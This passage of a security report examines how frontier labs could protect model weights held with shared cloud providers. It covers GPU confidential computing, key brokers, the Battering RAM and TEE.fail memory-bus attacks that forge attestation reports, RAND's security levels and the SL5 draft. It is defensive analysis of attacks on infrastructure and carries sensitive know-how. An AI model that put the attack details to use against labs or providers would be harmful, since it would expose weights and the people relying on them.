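Confidential computing provides such a test. It runs a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the processor hides from the rest of the machine, including the provider's software. On a server with NVIDIA GPUs, this environment is usually a confidential virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how it works.

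1. The main processor creates the virtual machine and encrypts its memory. The processor must be an Intel model with a feature called TDX or an AMD model with one called SEV. The provider's hypervisor can start and stop the virtual machine but can't read it.

2. The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine agrees a secret key with the GPU. The GPU can't reach the protected memory, so the driver leaves encrypted data in a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU collects and decrypts it. Each message carries a tag that exposes any change. Both sides also count the messages, so an attacker can't record one and send it again later. With a compatible processor, Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the direct connection instead, which is faster because it avoids the extra copying.

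3. The lab requests attestation reports for the virtual machine and the GPU and compares them with the values it expects.

4. A key broker, a program that holds the model's key, releases it only if the reports pass. Until then, as NVIDIA explains, the model stays encrypted.

5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted path. When the work ends, the hardware destroys its session keys and the GPU's state is cleared.

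This would stop the attacker with a forged token, who might get the encrypted file but couldn't get the broker to release the key to an ordinary server. It only works if the lab runs the broker somewhere the provider can't change its rules. The broker is also one more system that can fail. A large training run restarts many times a day, and each restart would probably need fresh keys, so a long broker outage would stop training.

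The confidential mode also closes some indirect routes into the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block every path from a BMC to a customer's data, leaving it only basic information about the card's health. The mode disables the GPU's debugging port and the performance counters, which might otherwise reveal something about the work. If the block on the BMC works as described, an intruder there can't read the weights from the GPU, even with full administrator rights.

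### How many accelerators can it protect?

Frontier models need many GPUs, but NVIDIA protects at most eight together on its B200 and B300 servers. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for running protected containers under Kubernetes add that all the GPUs in such a group must belong to one confidential virtual machine. That would be inconvenient for a provider that divides servers among customers, but it doesn't affect a lab that rents whole servers.

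OpenAI's GB300 racks probably can't use this mode. It requires Intel or AMD processors, according to the 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, and the racks' main processors are NVIDIA's own Grace chips. The next generation, Vera Rubin NVL72, doesn't have this limitation. NVIDIA says the system treats 72 GPUs, 36 of NVIDIA's Vera processors and the links between them as a single protected area. According to Tech Edition, production shipments were due to begin in the autumn of 2026, so few of these racks can have been running for long.

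Inference loses little speed, but Asad and Grunseid measured a 10% to 13% loss for training, which would lengthen a 90-day run to between 100 and 103 days. A lab might accept the delay for its most valuable model, but it would be tempted not to if a competitor were about to release one. NVIDIA advertises "near-unencrypted performance" for the whole Vera Rubin rack, but this may not hold for large training runs.

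In October 2026 NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, a version of its confidential computing service aimed at frontier labs. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that it lets them run sensitive work on dedicated physical servers owned by another company. The lab operates and verifies the machines itself, which NVIDIA says keeps the provider "outside the trusted boundary". Confidential Bare Metal suits a dedicated cluster better than a virtual machine does, because a lab that rents the whole server doesn't need the provider's hypervisor. The provider would still supply the power and carry out repairs.

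### Amazon's and Google's own chips

None of this applies to the Trainium chips at Rainier. AWS's Nitro System already keeps AWS staff out of a customer's memory by design, and in 2024 AWS announced that it planned to let customers decrypt data inside a verified environment connected to Trainium2. It is unclear whether Rainier uses anything like this. Even if it does, Amazon makes both the chip and the Nitro hardware that verifies the server, and it runs the usual key service. A lab could keep the key elsewhere, but it would still rely on Amazon's attestation that the server was safe. The weights would be well protected against a rogue technician but poorly protected against someone who had compromised Nitro.

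Google runs Private AI Compute, a service that handles personal data for users of its products, on its own accelerators (TPUs) in a protected environment. Work on TPUs can therefore be protected, but a lab renting thousands of them may not get the same arrangement. Google Cloud does rent out confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs.

### Who uses it in 2026?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have said in 2026 that it keeps frontier weights under confidential computing, though both have shown interest. OpenAI called in 2024 for accelerators that would keep weights encrypted until they reached the chip, and Anthropic published research on confidential inference in 2025. NVIDIA names Apple and SpaceXAI among the companies using its confidential computing technology.

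Tech Edition lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and nine other clouds as adopting it. The list omits AWS and Google Cloud, but it is evidently incomplete, because NVIDIA's website directs customers to Google's service. Azure's inclusion is weak evidence about OpenAI's clusters, because a provider can offer a feature to ordinary customers without using it for its largest customer.

### What still has to be trusted

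The most demanding public assessment is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft. "SL5" means security that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though they may not endorse all of it.

The draft objects that Blackwell relies on the main processor's trusted execution environment to isolate the GPU's memory and verify the code that runs there. If an attacker defeats Intel's or AMD's protection, NVIDIA's fails too. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect itself. It would block the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything and restore access only after encrypting the results. No host administrator could override this. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, showed that an accelerator can work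 this way without trusting the main processor.

Checking signatures on the accelerator's code isn't enough either. Suppose the lab has approved one operation that copies a block of memory and another that prepares results for sending. Both are harmless in the usual order, but an intruder on the host might be able to send out the weights by calling them in a different order. The accelerator's firmware could enforce an approved sequence, but this requires the chip maker's help. A lab could avoid relying on the chip maker by combining small operations into larger ones that it has checked as a whole, though this would make the software more complicated.

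Researchers have also found smaller leaks. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, found that the mode encrypts the contents of some messages between the driver and the GPU but not information about how they are queued. The study described the mode as a major step forward, but difficult to analyse because parts of it are proprietary. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a paper which found that a malicious host could infer data from a confidential virtual machine by watching how it used shared parts of the processor. Intel says carefully written software can prevent this. The weights are probably not the easiest target for this kind of spying, since a model reads most of them in much the same pattern whatever their values. Users' text and encryption keys may be more exposed.

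### Battering RAM and TEE.fail

In two attacks in the autumn of 2025, researchers instead targeted a server's memory by putting a small device between it and the processor. An attacker would need physical access to the main board to do this.

KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the University of Birmingham announced an attack called Battering RAM in September. Their device cost less than 50 euros and could access memory that Intel's and AMD's protections should have secured. The researchers warned that maintenance staff would have enough access to use such a device and that the attack would leave no trace. The attack worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

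The TEE.fail attack, which followed in October, worked on the DDR5 memory in current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment that cost under $1,000, where earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. The processors are vulnerable because they always encrypt the same data in the same way, which lets an observer recognise repeated values. Intel's earlier design for personal computers didn't do this, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, and Intel gave up that safeguard to protect a terabyte.

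The team extracted an Intel processor's secret attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They could use it to forge reports for servers that had no protection. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from one computer as if it belonged to another, and ran GPU work unprotected while passing NVIDIA's checks. A key broker that relied on such reports would release the key that decrypts the weights.

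The chip makers mostly declined to fix these problems. AMD plans no fix for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) because it says physical attacks are outside what the product is meant to resist. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that no update could change how existing processors encrypt memory. NVIDIA acknowledged the issue and was preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

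Companies sometimes fix flaws that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another flaw that required physical access, which AMD fixed in December 2025, presumably because new firmware was enough. The companies' documents also differ slightly on what is out of scope. Thiergart and colleagues write that commercial products exclude physical attacks, but NVIDIA's white paper excludes only "sophisticated" ones. One of its goals is that devices placed on a server's memory connections "cannot leak data or code". The white paper is dated August 2025, less than two months before Battering RAM.

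A lab with a dedicated cluster can defend against forged reports better than most customers can. These reports are dangerous chiefly because an attacker can take a key from any suitable machine, perhaps one bought second-hand, and use it to impersonate a server in the lab's cluster. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only particular processors that are known to be in secure places, and a lab can get a list of its processors from the provider when the servers arrive. The attacker would then have to open one of those servers, which could happen during repairs or on the way from the factory. To prevent this, the lab would have to rely on guards, cameras and inspections, which the provider usually runs.

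### The effect on each shared layer

The table shows how much these measures would limit each layer's ability to read the weights if a lab used all of them. The lab would encrypt checkpoints before upload, use its own broker, and cover every accelerator with a protected area and encrypted links. No current announcement describes a frontier cluster that works this way.

| Shared layer | Power to read the weights | What an intruder could still try |
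|---|---|---|
| Management controllers | Much reduced | Flaws in the GPU's lockout or in the processor's protection |
| Network between accelerators | Removed where every link is encrypted | Learning from the timing and volume of traffic |
| Main-board and BMC firmware | Reduced | Attacks on the processor's protection from beneath the operating system |
| Processor and accelerator firmware | Unchanged | Hostile code with a genuine signature, which passes attestation |
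| Identity system | Removed for stored checkpoints, if the broker ignores the provider's tokens | Deleting the checkpoints |
| Control plane and orchestrator | Reduced | Opening a command line inside an approved program, if the lab's software allows it |
| Provider's staff and support tools | Reduced for remote access, unchanged for physical access | Devices on the memory connections |

The firmware inside the processor and the accelerator is the hardest layer to keep the weights from, because it handles them in readable form and also produces the evidence that the system has not been tampered with. A lab whose hardware has no confidential mode could still get some protection against the identity system by encrypting checkpoints before upload, which needs no special chips. But an intruder who could start a program on the lab's servers might be able to get the key there.

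Encryption does not prevent interruptions. The provider must be able to cut a server's power or disconnect it from the network, and anyone who takes over the systems that do this can do the same. A lab that relies on an external key also gives attackers another target, because disabling the device that holds the key makes every checkpoint unusable.

Encryption protects only partly against sabotage. The tags on encrypted data would reveal that a message or file had been altered, but not that an old file had replaced a new one. Someone with write access to storage might restore last week's checkpoint, which would decrypt without error, so the lab needs its own record of which checkpoint is the latest.

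In *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, Garland (2026) says Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated how an attacker who compromised the infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks. Still, a lab that put all its effort into keeping its weights secret could have its model altered even if nobody stole it.

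## What would it take to stop sharing these layers?

Even if a lab encrypted everything it could, it would still depend on the provider's power switches and on firmware that many other customers run. It could instead try to stop sharing by giving its cluster a separate control plane, identity system and staff, and perhaps a separate building. How much of this is worth the cost depends on who is likely to attack.

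### Which attackers can use the shared routes?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts about how someone might steal a frontier model's weights. It lists 38 attack vectors and sorts attackers into five classes by capability, from an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to a state operation with 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and several years.

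RAND scored each attack vector from 1, for a chance of success of up to 20%, to 5, for more than 80%. These five bear most directly on shared clouds and on isolation:

| Way in | Amateur | Skilled individual | Crime syndicate or insider | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside code in the company's software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
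| Suppliers with access to its information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Secret material behind its access controls | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Digital access to an isolated network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Cloud providers mostly belong in the first row. RAND's examples there include the 2023 theft of Microsoft's signing key and ChaosDB, a flaw in Azure that let outsiders take over customers' accounts.

The scores assume an average technology company with basic security, and an attack counts as a success even if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights. So a 5 doesn't mean that a state would have an 80% chance of stealing Claude. The experts also disagreed widely about supply-chain attacks. The scores date from 2024, before AI made it much easier to find flaws, so they probably understate what the weaker attackers can now do.

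The last row shows roughly how much isolation could help. A standard state operation scores 5 against a company's services but only 2 against an isolated network, while a top-priority operation still scores 4. RAND cites a study that found 17 malware families, all with suspected links to states, that used USB devices to enter isolated networks over 15 years. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly required its makers to attack five suppliers first. Isolated networks also get connected by accident, which one expert told RAND happened about 300 times a year on classified networks.

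### Where the ordinary cloud stops being enough

RAND also describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the matching class of attacker. At SL1, using an ordinary cloud is an advantage because the provider already guards its buildings and maintains its login systems. By SL3, RAND calls for a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud, and machines that no other organisation uses.

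RAND doubts that a standard cloud service can meet SL4, though "a more boutique service" might. The lab's hardware would need at least its own room, and physical limits on its connections would have to keep the data leaving each year to a small fraction of the size of the weights, such as 5%. For a four-terabyte model, that is 200 gigabytes a year, or about 51 kilobits per second. That is enough for about 1,000 words of text a second, which might suit a research group but not a public service with millions of users. A lab could run many copies of the model behind separate limits, but a thief who controlled 100 of them could take out five models' worth of data a year.

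RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others expected them to fail against thieves and obstruct legitimate work. They agreed even less about the highest security levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

SL5 requires a completely isolated network for training, with no more than 50 gigabytes of data leaving each month. The lab would have to build its hardware and software itself or get them from exceptionally trusted suppliers. RAND concluded that no one could reach SL5 in 2024, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

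### The SL5 draft of March 2026

Thiergart and colleagues try to turn SL5 into requirements a lab could build to. Their organisation, the SL5 Task Force, wants labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to.

The draft describes one isolated zone inside another. The outer zone, the SL5 Network, covers the development, training and internal use of protected models. It has no connection to outside networks, but it may join several sites, including offices in a city. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

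The weights stay in the inner zones, called Weight Enclaves. Each enclave is in a single facility, and no network directly connects enclaves. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and anything too large for that limit must travel on encrypted drives. Enclaves run only code that the lab has tested and signed, so researchers can't experiment in interactive sessions there. AI-written experiments run in the outer zone.

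The rooms follow rules that US agencies use for intelligence secrets. They generally have no windows, and the racks that process protected models need shielding against radio emissions. Two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and everyone without that clearance, including the provider's or manufacturer's technicians, needs an escort who has it. This is stricter than Microsoft's use of digital escorts, but the draft doesn't require the escort to understand the repair.

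These requirements would cut most remote routes into the cluster. They say much less about who runs the systems that remain inside.

| Shared path | What the draft would cut | What it leaves unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Control plane and orchestrator | Commands from the provider's outside systems | Whether the lab or the provider runs the replacement inside |
| Identity system | Tokens issued by an outside service on request | Who runs the inside service; the draft's identification rules cover only accelerators |
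| Management network | Connections from other clusters and from the internet | Any specific protection for BMCs inside the cluster |
| Firmware updates | Direct downloads from the manufacturer | How fast to patch, and how to limit a bad release |
| Support | Remote sessions and automatic uploads | Repairs, spare parts and failed drives; there is no section on maintenance |

Some of these gaps are deliberate. This version covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chip features. A later one is supposed to build on the US military's rules for clouds that hold secret data. Thiergart and colleagues also haven't settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, so it could still share a building with the provider's other customers.

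Firmware is the clearest case of a layer that stays shared. Accelerators in an enclave may run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed with the same key that protects its other customers. If someone stole that key or altered a release before signing, a normal update might bring malicious firmware into the isolated cluster. Under the draft, labs would test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, but only to confirm that the security features work, for example that a chip rejects unsigned code.

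### Separate, or only a copy?

Separate clouds already exist. AWS GovCloud has its own identity system and is run by US citizens on US soil. AWS also has classified Regions with no internet connection. Most credentials stolen from the main cloud wouldn't work against a lab in GovCloud, but the lab would share GovCloud's control plane with many agencies and contractors. Each GovCloud account is also linked to an ordinary AWS account for billing and support.

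The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, goes further in some respects. It has its own billing and identity systems, and residents of the European Union operate it. AWS says those staff have a copy of the source code so they could keep the cloud running if it lost contact with the rest of the company. However, it still runs AWS's code on AWS's hardware. The design mainly addresses European worries about control from abroad, and a US lab might gain little from having EU residents operate the cloud.

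Providers also install equipment on customers' own sites. With AWS Outposts, the customer secures the room, but the control plane stays in an AWS Region. If the connection fails, running programs continue, but the customer can't start new ones in the normal way. Google offers a version of its cloud that needs no link to Google or the internet, and the customer can choose another company to operate it.

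A lab would get the most complete separation by owning and running its own data centre, where it would choose the identity system and orchestrator and decide who enters the building. But owning a data centre doesn't by itself separate these layers from other users. Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, and Google Cloud's customers depend on much of the same infrastructure.

| Form of separation | Identity system and its keys | Staff | Control software | Firmware suppliers |
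|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Region | Separate from the main cloud | Restricted by citizenship or clearance | Copied | Shared |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Separate | EU residents | Copied | Shared |
| Outposts | Shared | The provider's | Shared | Shared |
| Disconnected cloud on the customer's site | Separate | Customer, provider or another operator | Copied | Shared |
| Data centre the lab owns and runs | The lab's | The lab's and its contractors | The lab's choice | Mostly shared |

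A copy of the control software has the same flaws as the original, but the two don't share live data or keys. If a bad policy had entered the database of a disconnected cloud in June 2025, it would not have reached Google's other customers within seconds. But a hostile software release would reach every copy whose operator installed it.

Separate systems can still share staff, as the US Defense Department's cloud did under Microsoft's escort arrangement. A lab negotiating for a separate control plane should therefore ask who will maintain it and from where.

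### What separation costs

Isolation slows patching just as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws. At SL3, RAND wants critical updates, including firmware, installed on production systems within seven days. Under the SL5 draft, the lab screens all outside data for attacks in a staging area before letting it through. A team would have to bring in each patch this way, then test and install it without the provider's usual remote tools. In the meantime, the isolation should make many flaws harder to exploit, but not those that an insider or an infected drive could use.

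A separate cloud also tends to have fewer services, because the provider has to install and support each one again. This probably matters less to a frontier lab than to an ordinary business, since a training cluster needs little beyond storage, networking and an orchestrator. The lack of spare capacity could be a bigger problem. The provider of a large cloud may be able to replace a failed server from its general stock, but an isolated cluster needs its own stock on site.

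Keeping two authorised people present at each site around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. They might be unable to do much else while escorting technicians. RAND's SL4 calls for a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of them with direct experience of capable state attackers. A lab with Anthropic's revenue can pay for such a team, but there may not be enough qualified people to hire.

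Thiergart (2025) also argued in *Security* that government clearances are too slow for AI companies, that many of their technical staff are not US citizens, and that most engineers would not agree to move to a remote data centre. The SL5 draft partly addresses these obstacles by allowing secure offices in cities and replacing government clearances with private vetting. But Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting may be too weak against the attackers they have in mind.

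Training across several sites would be hardest. A courier taking a four-terabyte drive from one enclave to another every day would carry as much data as a steady connection of about 370 megabits per second, less than a two-thousandth of the speed of one GPU's 800-gigabit link. The delay would be a bigger problem than the low speed, because chips that train together normally exchange corrections at every step. Under these rules, Microsoft couldn't run a single conventional training job across Wisconsin and Georgia. The draft suggests that reinforcement learning might work with one exchange a day, but calls the idea speculative. It also lists the security of long-distance links as an open question.

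Serving customers is another difficulty. In 2025 Thiergart wasn't sure whether a lab could keep running inference at all at SL5. The draft's main example is a lab that uses its best models to automate its own research. The draft recommends sending only necessary results out of an enclave, without the model's intermediate reasoning. A lab could isolate its newest model this way and sell access to older ones from an ordinary cloud, but the older models' weights would be as exposed as before.

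Isolating the weights also doesn't protect the methods used to make them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) identify 44 ways to acquire a lab's technical ideas, which exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. They argue that protecting these ideas at the highest security levels would restrict daily work more than protecting the weights does, and that a lab may reasonably choose a lower level for them. But a rival who learned the methods might be able to train a similar model without stealing anything from the cluster.

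### Is the provider's security team better?

A lab has good reasons to stay with its provider. RAND advises small and medium-sized organisations to rely on large security platforms, and it advises even very rich organisations mainly to add to existing infrastructure rather than replace it. A lab that left AWS and bought ordinary servers would give up Nitro and might get a conventional BMC instead. It would also have to build logging, key storage and repair systems that AWS has been improving for years, and a beginner's mistake in any of these could expose the weights.

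A large provider's engineers may make fewer mistakes per system, but each mistake can affect far more customers, as with Microsoft's stolen key and the Actor-token flaw, and that attracts more attackers.

This reply is a stronger argument for public policy than for a single lab deciding where to put its weights. The lab loses the same thing whether a flaw exposes it alone or along with 10,000 others. If the lab is already a top target for several governments, leaving a shared cloud won't make it a much less attractive one. But leaving does protect it from attacks that start with another customer or with the provider's general staff, and gives it more control over how its systems work.

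The two sides could be reconciled if the provider's engineers ran a partition for one lab. The lab would keep Nitro or its equivalent and the provider's experience, but have its own signing keys, control plane and administrators. Only an inside attacker or a hostile update could then easily exploit a flaw in the copied software. The provider would lose some of the savings that make clouds cheap, though this may be tolerable on a contract worth $100 billion. Such a partition seems a better first step for most labs than building everything themselves, but it would not satisfy a lab that distrusted the provider.

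Governments might pay for part of the work. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible projects, and joint public and private investment in AI security came sixth for importance. The argument is that some protections cost more than a single company can justify commercially. (Several of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to labs and could benefit from the recommendations.)

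The eighth item on the same list was a tamper-proof module for weights. RAND had proposed something similar for SL5. Its sealed device would store the weights and run the model but have no function for releasing them. If it worked, a lab could leave more of the surrounding systems shared. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and a frontier model would need many of them, connected by fast links.

### What the labs have built

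Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some perhaps starting on parts of SL4. She based this on her dealings with the companies, since none of them publishes its level. The same month, Anthropic said it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, as part of protections aimed mainly at non-state attackers. When OpenAI described the changes it made to its systems in August 2026, it did not mention a separate cloud.

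Fluidstack's security chief and staff from both labs contributed to the SL5 draft, but the draft records no promise by any lab to build to its requirements.

Both labs have new sites outside the largest clouds, Anthropic's with Fluidstack and OpenAI's leased from SB Energy. Neither has said publicly whether these sites will have their own identity systems and management networks, or who will run them. If the labs do want SL5 by 2028, these sites may be among their best opportunities, because shielding, guarded entrances and separate rooms are much harder to add to a finished building. Chip features take even longer, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that a lab has to ask for them while the manufacturer is still designing the chip.
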